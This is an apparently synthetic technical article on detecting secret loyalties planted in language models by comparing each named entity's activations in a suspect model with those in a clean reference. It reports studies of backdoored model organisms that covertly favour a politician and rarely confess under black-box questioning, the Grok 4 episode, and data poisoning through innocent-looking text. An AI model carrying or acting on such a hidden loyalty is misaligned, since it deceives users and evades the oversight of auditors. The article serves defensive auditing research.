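# Finding a planted preference by comparing how two models represent each named entity

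## What the audit looks for and what it needs

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn these models into assistants by training them further on examples of good answers, and anyone who controls part of that training can secretly add an aim of their own. An employee, a foreign intelligence service or a supplier of training data might teach a model to favour one politician, company or state while still answering ordinary questions normally. Researchers call the search for such hidden aims alignment auditing.

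One form of audit compares a suspect model with a reference model, an earlier or related version that the auditor believes to be free of the planted aim. The auditor gives both models the same sentences about several thousand people, companies, states and movements, and records how each model represents each name internally. The auditor then looks for a name whose representation differs between the two far more than the other names' do. No published study seems to have run the whole procedure at that scale. The case for it rests on tests of its separate steps and of closely related methods, which have had mixed results.

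### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a deliberately caused tendency of a model to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, that has not been disclosed to the model's operators, auditors or users. The terms come from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues, which names hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals. If a company writes in its public specification that the model should promote the company's products, the loyalty is open, and customers and journalists can object to it. "Loyalty" here means a disposition produced by training and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

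*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, sorts loyalties by how often they come into play and how much the model chooses for itself. At one extreme is the backdoor, long familiar in computer security, where a secret trigger such as an odd string of characters switches on one fixed misbehaviour. At the other, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and decides how to do it. In the essay's example, which lies between the two, Kim Jong Un's agents train a model that behaves normally on 99% of queries but nudges users toward Pyongyang's view when the conversation turns to Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions.

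In July 2025, within days of the release of Grok 4, a widely used chatbot model from Elon Musk's company xAI, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. This behavior resembled a loyalty. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in the weblog post *Grok*, reproduced it on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of his posts on X, and the answer was "Israel". The Decoder (2025) collected similar cases on abortion and immigration, and noted that a question about the best type of mango set off no such search. The effect was fragile, though. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. In another user's run, it searched for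 Grok's own past statements and answered "Palestine".

Nobody has shown that anyone planted this, and Grok displayed its searches for anyone to read, which an attacker would want to avoid. Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation, and found no mention of Musk. Willison guessed that the model had inferred who owned its maker and used that person's views as a guide. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and changed the prompt. According to The Decoder, the company also wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself. A model can therefore treat one named person specially without anyone having planted the preference, so an auditor who finds special treatment still has to investigate where it came from.

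### What happens inside a model at a name

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A rare surname may take three or four. For every token the model keeps a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers or several thousand, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors of the current token and of the tokens before it, computes something from them, and adds the result to the current token's vector. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for its value at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

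$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + u_{\ell,t}$$

where $u_{\ell,t}$ is what layer $\ell$ adds. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next. An activation is one such value $h_{\ell,t}$, the numbers for one token at one layer.

An entity audit reads the model's activation at the last token of a name, such as "Emmanuel Macron". Because each layer can draw on earlier tokens, by the middle layers this activation usually holds associations the model has learned (France, president), and it may hold something like an attitude.

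A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts them, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. Fine-tuning trains a checkpoint further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of texts. The fine-tuned model's weights usually stay fairly close to the original's, so a direction in the residual stream that represented "French" in the original probably still represents something similar in the fine-tuned model. Two models trained from different random starting weights don't share directions in this way, even if they have the same size and design, so subtracting one's activations from the other's would give noise.

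Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning has changed inside a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) recommends it to auditors because they can examine the change instead of a whole model in isolation. There is some reason to expect readable changes, since Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject.

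### What the auditor must hold

The auditor needs the weights of both models, since a company's public chat service returns words and no activations. Only the developer and inspectors with privileged access can therefore run the audit, unless the weights are public, in which case anyone can. The two models must also have the same architecture, meaning the same number of layers and the same vector length, and they should share an ancestor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) studies backdoors in the same setting. Its auditor has the suspect model and the model it was fine-tuned from, but doesn't know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the poisoned training data.

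When the exact parent is unavailable, an auditor can build a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model, possibly from another family, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about ten thousand ordinary chatbot prompts. The substitute learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so a large remaining difference on a new prompt is a warning sign. In their tests, prompts related to the hidden behaviour ranked well above chance by this difference. In an entity audit, however, this method could erase the difference the auditor wants to see. Ordinary chats often mention presidents and large companies, so the substitute could also learn the suspect's altered treatment of a famous principal. Removing every prompt that names a candidate entity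 from the fine-tuning data should help.

The auditor also needs a reason to trust the reference, because if it already carries the loyalty, the comparison won't reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues and Petrowitsch and colleagues both assume a clean reference. In practice, the reason might be that the developer saved the checkpoint before the suspected person had any access to the training, or that someone else has had custody of it since. A close ancestor also makes a better reference. Months of legitimate training separate a raw base model from the finished assistant, and that training will have changed how the model represents many names for reasons unrelated to a planted preference.

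### Why questioning the model is not enough

Getting a model's weights is unnecessary trouble if questioning the model is enough. In January 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies data poisoning attacks, still guessed in a rough note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), that black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, "could probably catch a secret loyalty". Four months later Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this for one kind of loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

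The model organisms, which are models with a known hidden behaviour on which others can try out detection methods, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, in three sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The training set held 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to act in a way that would help one particular politician, and the model encouraged it. In others, the user lacked the extreme intent or had it on behalf of a different politician, and the model refused. A training penalty kept the model's behaviour on everyday chats close to the original's.

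All three models learned the loyalty, and each encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They did so in at most one conversation in 40 when the extreme intent was missing, and at most one in 100 when the politician was the wrong one. Much of this selectivity came from the refusals in the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the encouraging examples also encouraged users on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, though the judge model probably overcounted here. These were mostly politicians who resembled the principal, with 9 cases in 17 conversations for one politician and none in 11 for another. An entity audit of a crudely trained model might therefore show the representations of several similar names shifting together.

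Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors with five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five techniques: asking the model directly, writing the first words of its answer, writing the first words of its private notes, prompting it without the chat format, and letting it write the user's part as well. Each technique produced 30 replies per model, and the table shows the percentage of the 150 replies in which the model revealed the loyalty.

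| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The same, and the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, and the principal's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

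A reply counted only if it named the principal, gave the right condition and described the right behaviour, so the zeros rule out full confessions but not hints. Models under such questioning also invent loyalties. About a third of the replies that the automatic judge first flagged (35 of 106) turned out to be false when a person read them. The auditor in this experiment knew what a true confession looked like, but a real auditor would not.

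Petri, an automated agent that looks for bad behaviour by holding whole conversations with a model, did no better at the lower levels. In 20 audits per model and level, it never triggered the loyalty at levels 1 to 3, and at level 4 its scores for trained and untrained models were hard to tell apart. At level 5, a human reader found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, because the prompts were extreme.

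The contrast between levels 3 and 4 matters most for an entity audit. The auditor gained nothing from knowing the condition without the name, but got a few true confessions from knowing the name without the condition. A method that recovered the name from the model's internals would therefore supply the more useful of the two facts. An auditor who then went back to asking questions would still have a hard time proving anything, because the rate of true confessions was only 3% to 6% per reply.

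Reading the training data did work. Lamerton and Roger had a small language model rate how worrying samples of it looked, and even when only 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three samples with the top rating was poisoned. But an auditor with only a finished model has no training data to read, and innocent-looking data may also carry a preference. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model prompted to love the United Kingdom wrote answers to general questions. Researchers deleted every overt reference to the country, but a different model fine-tuned on the remaining text still favoured it.

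These results come from small open models, a single politician and one training recipe, and a broader loyalty might show more often. Some limits of questioning do not depend on the recipe, however. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared ways of describing how two models' answers differ, and no method found that one model had learned to assume its users were women. Studying outputs cannot reveal a difference that never reaches them. Lamerton and Roger end by asking others to try white-box methods, which look at activations and weights, on their models.

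### Why go through the entities one by one

An audit that looks inside a model needs to know what to look for, but the trigger for an ordinary backdoor could be anything, such as a string, a date, a topic or a turn of phrase. Neural Cleanse, an older defence for image classifiers, avoided this problem by searching over the possible outputs instead. For each label, it computed the smallest change that would make the classifier assign that label to any image, then flagged labels that needed an unusually small change. A language model has too many possible outputs to search this way.

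*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a defender can list the possible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, because only so many actors could plausibly have a model trained to serve them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number at about 25 high-priority names, chiefly senior officials in a few states and the heads of AI companies, and at 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to the training systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* regards the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists the possible attackers as states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems. The list has to cover beneficiaries because an attacker may serve someone else, as when an insider acts for a foreign government. A misaligned AI that planted a loyalty to itself might not be on the list under any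 name.

The second step of the argument is that something inside a loyal model must differ for the principal and for nobody else. To serve the principal in situations its training never covered, the model has to distinguish that actor from others, have some grasp of what the actor wants, and give those wants special weight. The argument is weakest here, because the difference need not show at the principal's name in a neutral sentence. A model may have learned all about the politician before anyone tampered with it. The tampering might then add only a rule for what to do when an extremist turns up, and barely change the activation at the name. For loyalties behind a password, by the essay's own account, the revealing reasoning may appear only when the password is present.

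The same essay also raises an objection to its own case. There are fewer possible principals than possible triggers, but each principal takes more work to check. Checking a suspected trigger takes one input and a look at the output, while checking for loyalty to a given actor takes a battery of tests across many situations and some way to tell favouritism from noise. Lamerton and Roger reach a similar view from their own data. When they repeated the level-5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in the principal's place, the true principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores, so a sweep over names can work. But the sweep has to cover every pairing of a name with an activation condition, at about 20 audits per pairing. For 2,000 names and ten conditions, that makes 400,000 audits.

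Comparing activations takes little compute, even for thousands of names, because both models only need to read some sentences containing each name. The auditor can then run the compute-heavy behavioural tests on only the few names that stand out.

A separate difficulty is defining what it means for an entity to stand out. In their May 2026 research agenda, Kwon and nine co-authors define the target for interpretability as a model that gives one entity special status in guiding its actions. They warn that such a representation may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of the entity, and that a narrow loyalty built on a trigger may leave a fainter trace. Fine-tuning a model on a year of news will also change how it represents the entities in the news, even if it creates no loyalty to any of them.

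*LoyalLens*, a small July 2026 project by 2vane, trained one model to favour a fictional principal and a second on the same prompts with neutral answers. A simple classifier reading the activations told the two models apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The project then measured how strongly the first model favoured the principal in a set of decisions, and whether the favour grew with what the principal stood to gain. The model favoured the principal throughout, but the size of the stakes made no clear difference. The principal was therefore not functioning as a reason to act, so the model had a planted preference but not loyalty in the stricter sense.

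### The order of the work

The auditor first lists candidate entities, including many that nobody suspects, to learn how much the representation of an ordinary name differs between the two models. The auditor then chooses sentences containing each name, runs both models on them, and measures the change at the name in three ways: how far the activation has moved, whether it has become more favourable or trusting, and which words the change corresponds to. A statistical test picks out any entity whose activation has moved much further than the rest. Before reporting that entity, the auditor looks for innocent explanations and tests whether the suspect model behaves differently when the entity's interests are at stake.

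## Choosing the entities, the prompts and the token to read

To interpret a change in the suspect model's activation at "Emmanuel Macron", the auditor needs to know how much the activations at the names of comparable people have changed. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* similarly proposes comparing a model's treatment of one actor with the random variation in its attitudes towards entities in general. Most of the list should therefore be entities that nobody suspects.

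### Building the list

The list of entities starts with the suspects, who number from a few dozen to about 2,000, depending on how many insiders the auditor includes. They should cover several types of actor. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten small test models: four loyal to nation-states, two to corporations, two to ideologies or movements, one to a political leader and one to an AI company executive. Every type of loyalty took hold to some degree. The loyal behaviour appeared in 50% to 100% of test cases, with the lowest rate for one of the ideologies and the highest for one of the states and the executive.

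Each suspect's near peers, such as rivals, predecessors and competing companies, belong on the list because even careful training can change how the model represents them. Lamerton and Roger kept their planted loyalty narrow by training on refusals that named other politicians. This may have moved the activations at those names as far as the activations at the principal's. If several politicians stand out together, one may be the principal and the others decoys.

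Lists of several thousand ordinary entities are practical. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) built six lists of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 items each, including places, historical figures and artworks. They ran every item through the open Llama-2 models and saved the activation at its last token at every layer. To remove obscure places from their world list, they kept only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. An auditor's list of 5,000 might hold 2,000 politicians and officials, 700 executives, 1,400 companies, 700 parties, movements and armed groups, and about 200 states. The group of states can't be enlarged, and an unusual change is harder to recognise among 200 names than among 2,000.

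Several properties of a name, including the type of entity it refers to, affect its activation regardless of the model's attitude toward that entity, so the auditor should record them for every entry. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the names grouped by type along the few directions in which the activations varied most, which is a reason to compare politicians with politicians and companies with companies.

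The frequency of a name in training text also matters. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the activation at the last token of a name, fed it back into the model without the original sentence, and trained a short prompt to make the model write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. They did better on names that occur often in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. The later statistics have to adjust for frequency, so the auditor can count how often each name occurs in a similar collection.

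Most names span several tokens; in the test data of Morand and colleagues, 87% had two or more. The model has to combine these tokens, and this can fail. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split English words that normally form one token and compared the results with the intact words. After "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions closely matched those after the whole word "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began a new word. Across twelve models, the tokens were combined in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The experiment excluded most surnames because it covered only words that also exist as a single token, but it gives some reason to distrust differences that appear only in the earliest layers. The auditor should also confirm that both models split every name in the same way, because a changed tokenizer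 would produce differences unrelated to attitude.

People and companies go by more than one name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether the activations at different mentions of one entity lie close together and apart from those of other entities. Across 7,877 entities and five models, they mostly did, but the separation was worse when an entity's names were very dissimilar. For cases like the basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2-7B scored 0.5, where 1 is perfect separation. The model's answers were also less consistent across dissimilar names. When Sakata and colleagues asked when and where organisations were founded or based, the most common answer made up 71% of replies across an organisation's similar names and 39% across dissimilar ones.

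The person a description such as "the Tesla CEO" refers to can change. If the suspect model was trained on later news than the reference model, the phrase may refer to someone else, which would shift its activation even without a planted preference. Each alias and description should therefore have its own entry, linked to the main one, and the first comparison should use the most common full name.

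Some names belong to several entities. In Sakata and colleagues' data, "Oxford" meant the city 26 times, the university 13 times, a town in Mississippi six times and a parliamentary constituency six times. The model resolves much of this ambiguity from context. In Llama-2-7B, the representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state overlap before the first layer but are clearly separate by layer 8.

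Finally, both models may be unfamiliar with some candidates, particularly employees with access to training systems. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give a usable test in *Do I Know This Entity?* They had the model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. In the middle layers of Google's open Gemma 2 models, they found directions that were active almost only at known names, and others active almost only at unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" direction made the smallest chat model refuse nearly every question about an entity. They had found that direction in the base model, which suggests that chat training tied refusals to a signal that already existed. If the suspect has had more chat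 training than the reference, unfamiliar names may therefore all shift together, and an auditor shouldn't compare them with famous ones.

Running this test on both models also identifies the names that only the suspect model has learned. These names deserve attention because an attacker who wants a model to serve an obscure person must first train it to recognize that person. However, people who became famous after the reference model's training data ended will show the same pattern. Names that neither model has learned, and a few hundred invented ones, show how far fine-tuning moves the representation of a name that carries almost no information.

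### Writing the prompts

The auditor writes sentences with a slot for a name, puts every entity into every slot, and gives both models exactly the same text. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's then cancels much of what the sentence itself contributes. If the reference is a base model that was not trained on chat formatting, plain text makes the comparison fairer.

The exact wording of the prompt may not matter much. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to predict a place's location from the activation at its name. Putting a question about its latitude and longitude before the name, or a hint that it was in New York, made little or no difference. Ten random tokens before the name made the predictions considerably worse, and writing the name in capitals made them somewhat worse. Ordinary sentences and spelling are therefore the safe option.

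Word order matters more, because the activation at a name can't reflect the words that follow it, such as the clarification in "Georgia, a country in the Caucasus". Sakata and colleagues solved this by giving the model each sentence twice in a row and reading the activation at the name in the second copy. An auditor can more simply put the type before the name, as in "the country Georgia".

Three kinds of prompt are useful.

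| Prompt | Example | What a change there may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mention | "Today's topic is Emmanuel Macron" | The model's general associations with the entity have changed |
| Neutral description | "The delegation arrived early and met the politician Emmanuel Macron" | The change carries over into ordinary text |
| Decision with a stake | "A newspaper has a story that would damage Emmanuel Macron. Asked whether to print it, the editor should" | The model weighs the entity's interests differently |

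A bare mention gives the cleanest measurement because the activation contains the least other material, but it can't separate a planted preference from the effects of a year of additional news. Using several neutral descriptions averages out the peculiarities of single sentences. Decision prompts come closest to measuring loyalty itself, since a planted rule may apply only when the politician has something at stake. They are also noisier, because the activation reflects newspapers and editors as well as the politician.

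The decisions have to make sense for every type of entity. A newspaper story can damage a company or a movement, but a movement can't apply for a bank loan as a company can. Each decision should also have a mirrored version in which the same action would help the entity. An unusual change that appears in both versions may come from the name alone, while a difference between the versions depends on the entity's interests.

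*Slot Machines*, a study of how models keep track of several entities in a text, found that the tokens of one entity also carry information about the entity named just before it. In a prompt about two competing companies, the activation at the second name therefore contains traces of the first. Naming one entity per prompt avoids this. Where a rival is necessary, the auditor can use the same invented company throughout and run each prompt with the two names in both orders.

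Of 40 prompts, eight might only mention the entity, 16 might describe it neutrally and 16 might involve a decision about it. A loyalty that appears only under some condition, such as when the user has extreme views, may not change the model's representation of the entity on any of these prompts.

### Where a model gathers what it knows about a name

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these parts recall facts. They ran a model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. In the noisy run, they restored one internal activation at a time to its original value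 and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered.

From these results they proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this by editing a single middle-layer MLP to make the model associate the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, with Paris.

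A plausible reason for the last token's role is that the model reads tokens in order. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that the word "Space" could begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so a model can't connect it with Seattle until it reaches "Needle".

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured the build-up directly in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They converted activations into ranked lists of words and measured what share of the top 50 also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the first token of the name, the token after the name, or the end of the prompt. For Joe Montana, the words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".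 Switching off the early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

The pattern also holds in newer models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated such experiments on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and again found early activity at the last token of the subject's name. In the Qwen family, however, early attention contributed more than the MLPs. Lamerton and Roger's test models belong to that family, as do xero91's. An auditor who reads the residual stream captures what both attention and the MLPs have added, so the difference doesn't change where to look. It would matter to an auditor who recorded only the MLPs' output.

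The studies disagree somewhat about the best depth. Sakata and colleagues separated entities best about a fifth of the way through the layers. Gurnee and Tegmark read locations and dates with increasing accuracy until about halfway through, where accuracy levelled off. Ferrando and colleagues found that the signals for known and unknown names peaked around layer 9 of Gemma 2's smallest model. Saving every layer avoids having to choose one in advance.

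All this evidence concerns facts such as birthplaces and owners, and none of these experiments planted a preference. A preference could plausibly be represented in the same place, because later layers use the activation at the name whenever the text concerns that entity. A rule that applies only when the model makes a decision could be represented elsewhere.

### Which token to read

The last token of the name is the natural first choice, though its activation doesn't hold everything about the name. When Morand and colleagues gave their strongest model the original sentence as well as the last-token activation, it reproduced 93% of the names, up from 64% without the sentence. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of the name also helped the model recover the name, but gave worse results when they tried to get from a landmark to its country. This suggests the average keeps more of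 the spelling and less of the meaning. An audit is about meaning, so this favours the last token. The choice may not matter much, though, since Sakata and colleagues got nearly the same trends either way.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of summarising a passage in one vector. The best, a mixture of averages, scored 0.780, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last token scored 0.764, and its results varied more between models. Nearly all the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about names of three or four tokens. It does support averaging if the auditor later compares whole answers.

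By the last token of the prompt, the model has moved on from collecting associations with the entity to preparing its next word, and the entity's traces are weaker. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) gives a measure of this fading. It tried to read how concrete or abstract a noun is from the last token of a prompt, and the results correlated with human ratings at 0.98 when the noun came last and at about 0.80 when other words followed it. In a bare mention, the prompt ends with the name, so there is only one position to read. In a decision prompt, a disposition to protect the principal would most directly affect the answer at the last token, so the auditor should read both that token and the end of the name.

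The auditor has to read the same kind of token for every entity and in both models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a direction estimated from the last tokens of texts did worse when it was applied to every token and the highest score was used. A detector for favourable sentiment built on the last tokens of names may likewise fail when applied at the end of a prompt.

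### Testing whether the measurement is stable

Running a prompt twice gives almost exactly the same activations, so doing so can't show how reliable an entity's score is. The noise comes from the choice of prompts, because a different 40 sentences would have given a somewhat different score. The auditor can estimate this noise by splitting the prompts into two halves with equal numbers of each kind of prompt. They then compute each entity's score on each half and correlate the two sets of scores.

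Suppose the score is an average over prompts. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance of the real differences between entities and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance that a single prompt adds. With 20 prompts in each half, the expected correlation is

$$r_{20} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/20}$$

The audit uses all 40 prompts, so its reliability is higher than this. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction from psychological testing, gives

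$$r_{40} = \frac{2\,r_{20}}{1 + r_{20}}$$

If a single prompt adds ten times as much variance as the real differences between entities, the halves correlate at 0.67 and the full set of 40 prompts has a reliability of 0.80. Doubling to 80 prompts would raise the reliability to 0.89. A single split can give a high correlation by chance, so it is better to repeat the calculation with many random splits and take the median.

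The two halves can correlate highly even if the measurement captures only frequency, because rare names may score higher than common ones in both. The auditor should therefore also correlate the halves within groups of entities of the same type and similar frequency. One extreme entity can also inflate the correlation, and a rank correlation guards against that.

The audit can still work when the correlation is low. If fine-tuning has moved nearly all names by about the same amount, the small remaining differences will be mostly noise and won't match between the halves, yet a planted principal could still come first in both. For any entity that stands out, its rank in each half is therefore more informative than the overall correlation. The three kinds of prompt also need separate calculations, because a preference that appears only in decisions would cause real differences between them.

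### What the measurement costs

With 5,000 entities, 40 prompts and two models, the audit takes

$$5{,}000 \times 40 \times 2 = 400{,}000$$

forward passes. In a forward pass the model reads a text once and writes nothing.

At 30 tokens per prompt, the two models together process 12 million tokens. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, for a total of about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$. A data-centre graphics processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second finishes in about half an hour. A model a hundred times larger would need a little over two days of processor time, spread over enough machines to hold it. The auditor can reuse the reference's activations for every other suspect descended from it, which halves the computation needed for each later audit.

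Storage depends on how many tokens and layers the auditor keeps. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes 8,192 bytes per layer, or about 262 kilobytes for all layers. A single forward pass can record every layer.

| What the auditor keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token of every prompt, all layers | 3.1 terabytes |
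| The last name token in every prompt, all layers | 105 gigabytes |
| The last token of the 16 decision prompts, in addition | 42 gigabytes |
| Only averages per entity, for each half of each kind of prompt | 16 gigabytes |

Saving only the averages permanently fixes one split of the prompts and makes it impossible to find out later which sentence caused an odd result. Saving the activations at the final token of the name in every prompt, and at the end of each decision prompt, takes about 147 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. If a developer won't let an outside inspector take raw activations off the premises, the inspector has to choose the random splits and the list of entities before the visit.

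Most of the work is manual. An auditor has to decide whether each "Georgia" in the list is the country or the US state, find each entity's aliases, and check that 40 sentences read naturally whether the entity is a president, a bank or a guerrilla movement. Running extra prompts takes so little computation that an auditor who finds low reliability can write another 40.

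## Measuring how far each entity's representation has moved

Once both models have read the prompts, the auditor has two activations for every name in every sentence, one from the suspect and one from the reference. Entity drift is the average difference between them. For entity $e$ at layer $\ell$, over $P$ prompts,

$$d_\ell(e) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[h^{S}_\ell(e,p) - h^{R}_\ell(e,p)\right]$$

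where $h^S$ and $h^R$ are the suspect's and the reference's activations at the last token of the name. The result is a vector as long as an activation, so it has a direction as well as a size.

### Removing the shift that all names share

Fine-tuning moves nearly every name, and much of that movement is the same for all of them. A model that has learned to answer in the style of an assistant may represent any name a little differently, whoever it belongs to. The common shift $c_\ell$ is the mean or median of the drift over all entities on the list. The auditor subtracts it:

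$$r_\ell(e) = d_\ell(e) - c_\ell$$

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the reference model's average activation at a name is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the suspect model's is (3.6, 4.2). The drift is (0.6, 0.2), with length 0.63, or 12.6% of the reference activation's length. If the shift common to all names is (0.4, 0.1), it accounts for most of this drift, and subtracting it leaves (0.2, 0.1), with length 0.22, or 4.5% of the reference activation's length.

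The length of a common shift can itself be used to compare training recipes. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by averaging a model's hidden representations over a set of prompts and measuring how far that average lies from the base model's.

With 5,000 entities, a single principal has a weight of only 1/5,000 in the mean, so one outlier barely affects it, but a large group can distort it. If a year of news has moved 1,000 politicians a long way, the mean moves too, and companies that hardly changed will appear to have shifted in the opposite direction. The median of each coordinate is less affected, as long as the group is well under half of the list. The auditor can also compute a separate common shift for each type of entity, which removes movement that only politicians share.

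Even then, ordinary names won't all move by the same amount. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models new facts about invented entities. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the mistakes to interference between overlapping representations. A training method that penalised the model for departing from its earlier predictions largely prevented the mistakes and kept the representations of entities outside the training data from drifting. So the near neighbours of any newly learned name will probably move further than other names, even though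 nobody has planted a preference about them.

### Noise that looks like movement

The auditor should average the difference vectors first and take the length afterwards, so that effects of single sentences can cancel. They don't cancel completely, and an activation has thousands of coordinates in which the leftovers add up. Suppose that the difference at a single prompt varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. After 40 prompts, the remaining noise has a squared length of about

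$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 0.1^2}{40} \approx 1.02$$

A name that hasn't moved would then have a drift of length 1. If some names are more sensitive to the prompt's wording than others, they will appear to have moved further.

The auditor can correct for noise using the two halves of prompts already needed for testing reliability. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the remainders for one entity on each half. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average the dot product $r_A \cdot r_B$ equals the squared length of the true remainder. For an entity whose representation hasn't moved, the product scatters around zero and is negative about half the time.

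A name's position in the text can also distort the measurement. Minder and colleagues ignored the first three tokens of each text when they computed the typical length of an activation, because activations there are often unnaturally long. Petrowitsch and colleagues skipped the first 16 positions when fitting one of their tools, because the statistics there are atypical. In a bare mention such as "Today's topic is Emmanuel Macron", the name ends at about the seventh token. Putting the same two neutral sentences before every prompt moves all the names past these early positions.

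### Turning the drift into a distance

To rank entities, the auditor has to reduce each remainder to one number. The simplest choice is Euclidean distance, which is the length of the remainder vector. *FisherEdit* (2026), a study of methods for rewriting single facts inside a model, uses it in a way that resembles an entity audit. For each rewritten fact, it compares how far the activation moved on the edited prompt with the average movement on ten neighbouring prompts that the edit should have left alone. Euclidean distance overstates the movement of names whose activation vectors are already long, because the same proportional change gives a larger number.

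Dividing by the length of the reference's activation corrects this and gives the 4.5% in the worked example, but it also makes names with short activations appear to have moved more.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the worked example, the suspect's activation is (3.2, 4.1) after the common shift is removed. The angle between that and (3, 4) is about 1.1 degrees, so the cosine distance is 0.0002. If the suspect's activation had kept its direction and become 20% longer, the cosine distance would be zero, so this measure would miss a preference that only strengthened existing associations.

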